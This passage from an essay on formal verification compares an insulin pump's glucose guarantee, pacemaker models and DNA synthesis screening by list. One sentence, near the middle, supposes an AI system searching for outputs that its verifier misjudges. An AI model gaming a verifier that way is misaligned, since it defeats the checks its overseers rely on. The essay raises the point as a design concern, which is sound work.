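The lower glucose limit shows what one contract demands of another. Suppose a patient's resting glucose is 80 mg/dL and it has fallen to 70. With average values, the body raises it by 0.028 × 10 = 0.28 mg/dL per minute, while the remaining insulin lowers it by 70X, where X is the strength of insulin's effect. Glucose cannot fall any further if

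X < 0.28/70 = 0.004 per minute

so the contract for X has to guarantee this. If the patient's natural recovery is 30% weaker, it has to guarantee a value below 0.0028. A pump cannot take insulin back, so the guarantee depends on how quickly the body clears it.

Singh and colleagues ran 300 three-day simulations of the three-variable model with varied patients and meals, and glucose always stayed in range. They then tried the same program on a simulator with 13 variables and a different structure. In six virtual patients eating three meals a day, glucose was in range for an average of 93.4% of the time. It was too high for the rest, about 95 minutes a day, and never too low.

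This is a good result for a controller, since the clinical target is only 70% of the time in range. But the guarantee that glucose never leaves the range did not hold when the model changed. The proof allowed for uncertain parameter values in three equations, but not for different equations. In the simple model, for example, the pump's insulin goes straight into the blood, whereas a real pump delivers it under the skin and the body takes time to absorb it. This delay probably explains part of the difference.

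Regulators now judge a medical model by its "context of use", the specific question it is used to answer. An international guideline adopted in January 2026 applies this approach to models in drug development. Balmus and colleagues report that there is still no agreed way to divide credibility among linked models of cells, tissues and organs. Regulators who want a single figure for such a chain therefore face the same choice between adding and multiplying, and have little evidence about how the errors are related.

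### Why these devices were easier to verify

A pacemaker detects when electrical events occur at two places in the heart. The heart's cells can affect the device only by changing those times, so a model that allows every possible timing is sound, even though nobody has reduced the heart to physics. A DNA synthesis machine also has a simple input, a string of letters, but the harm happens outside the machine, in a body or a population. A model that allowed every possible effect of a sequence would make the verifier reject every sequence.

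Both devices also have outcomes that doctors can define and measure. A glucose sensor takes a reading every few minutes, so if a model is wrong, the patient can usually find out the same day and eat some sugar or stop the pump. The program also does not have to predict exactly what a meal will do, because it can respond as glucose rises. Over longer periods, doctors can adjust the model. Balmus and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 72 patients in which researchers used each person's data to update the insulin settings every two weeks. Patients who could also experiment with their own simulated twin spent more time with their glucose in the target range.

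Scientists have far fewer chances to correct a model of a dangerous pathogen than a heart model used to verify a pacemaker. They cannot release a pathogen to test the model, and a real outbreak could harm many people before anyone had enough data to improve the model. Pacemaker verification has to account for unexpected heart behavior, but not for an AI system that searches for outputs its verifier misjudges.

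Even with these advantages, Jiang and colleagues could specify only simple properties based on heart rate. They note that a better measure of a pacemaker would include the body's demand for oxygen. Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Safety for SaMD*, recommend formal verification for the software in artificial organs. Several of them work for a company that sells such verification, but they are clear that it shows only that the code meets its specification in every execution the specification allows. Doctors and engineers still have to show that a device that meets the specification will keep a patient safe.

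### Lists of DNA sequences

Pacemaker researchers narrowed "the patient is well" to a claim about the time between heartbeats, which their models could cover. For DNA synthesis, a designer can narrow the specification to a list.

Suppose a machine stores a list of sequences that it must not make. The designer could try to prove that

for every order x, if x is on the list, the machine refuses x

The world model for this claim consists of the machine's hardware, its software and the list. It contains no biology, so engineers have a realistic chance of proving it. A different claim would be that

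for every order x, if the machine accepts x, then x is harmless

To prove this, a verifier would need to know what every accepted sequence could do in any organism under any conditions. The narrow claim implies the broad one only if the list contains every harmful sequence, and showing that would take the same knowledge.

Omohundro and Tegmark's machine accepts only orders signed by a biosafety authority, so it works from a list of approved sequences rather than harmful ones. It refuses a harmful sequence that nobody has recognised, unless the authority has approved it by mistake. If the authority approves 10,000 sequences, and each approval has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake could be as high as 10%, even with perfect hardware.

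A list of approved sequences also restricts legitimate research. There are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, possible sequences of only 100 letters, so no authority could approve in advance everything that scientists might need. Experts would have to review new designs as they arrived, which would require predicting what each sequence does.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concluded that AI tools could help design simple molecules, but that the available data were probably not sufficient to train a model that could reliably predict how a virus would spread or cause disease. Protein structure was easier to predict because researchers had already measured the structures of a great many proteins. By contrast, scientists had shared more than 15 million genome sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, but had measured the relevant properties of only a small fraction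 of those variants.

Newer models still have trouble with unfamiliar data. *A safety-centric perspective on innovation and risk*, a September 2026 review by Hassan, Anžel and colleagues, reports that one DNA model lost 23% of its accuracy on rare tumour types missing from its training data. Models trained mainly on European genomes did 18% to 41% worse on regulatory DNA from South Asian people. An error rate measured on familiar sequences therefore can't safely be treated as an upper limit on the error rate for new designs, which are the ones experts most need help with.

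Experts at a 2025 meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) said that uncertain data, differences between settings and the unwritten skills of laboratory workers make it hard to measure how much AI adds to biological capabilities. Because screening cannot catch every harmful order, they recommended it as one of several layers of protection, along with safeguards on AI models, monitoring and preparation for outbreaks.

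An imperfect predictor can still be useful within such a system. Reviewers could use it to decide which orders to examine first, or the machine could refuse orders that the predictor marks as suspicious. Neither use would weaken the proof that the machine refuses everything on its list, because the predictor could only add refusals. But if a favourable prediction could override the list, the proof would again depend on the predictor's model of biology.
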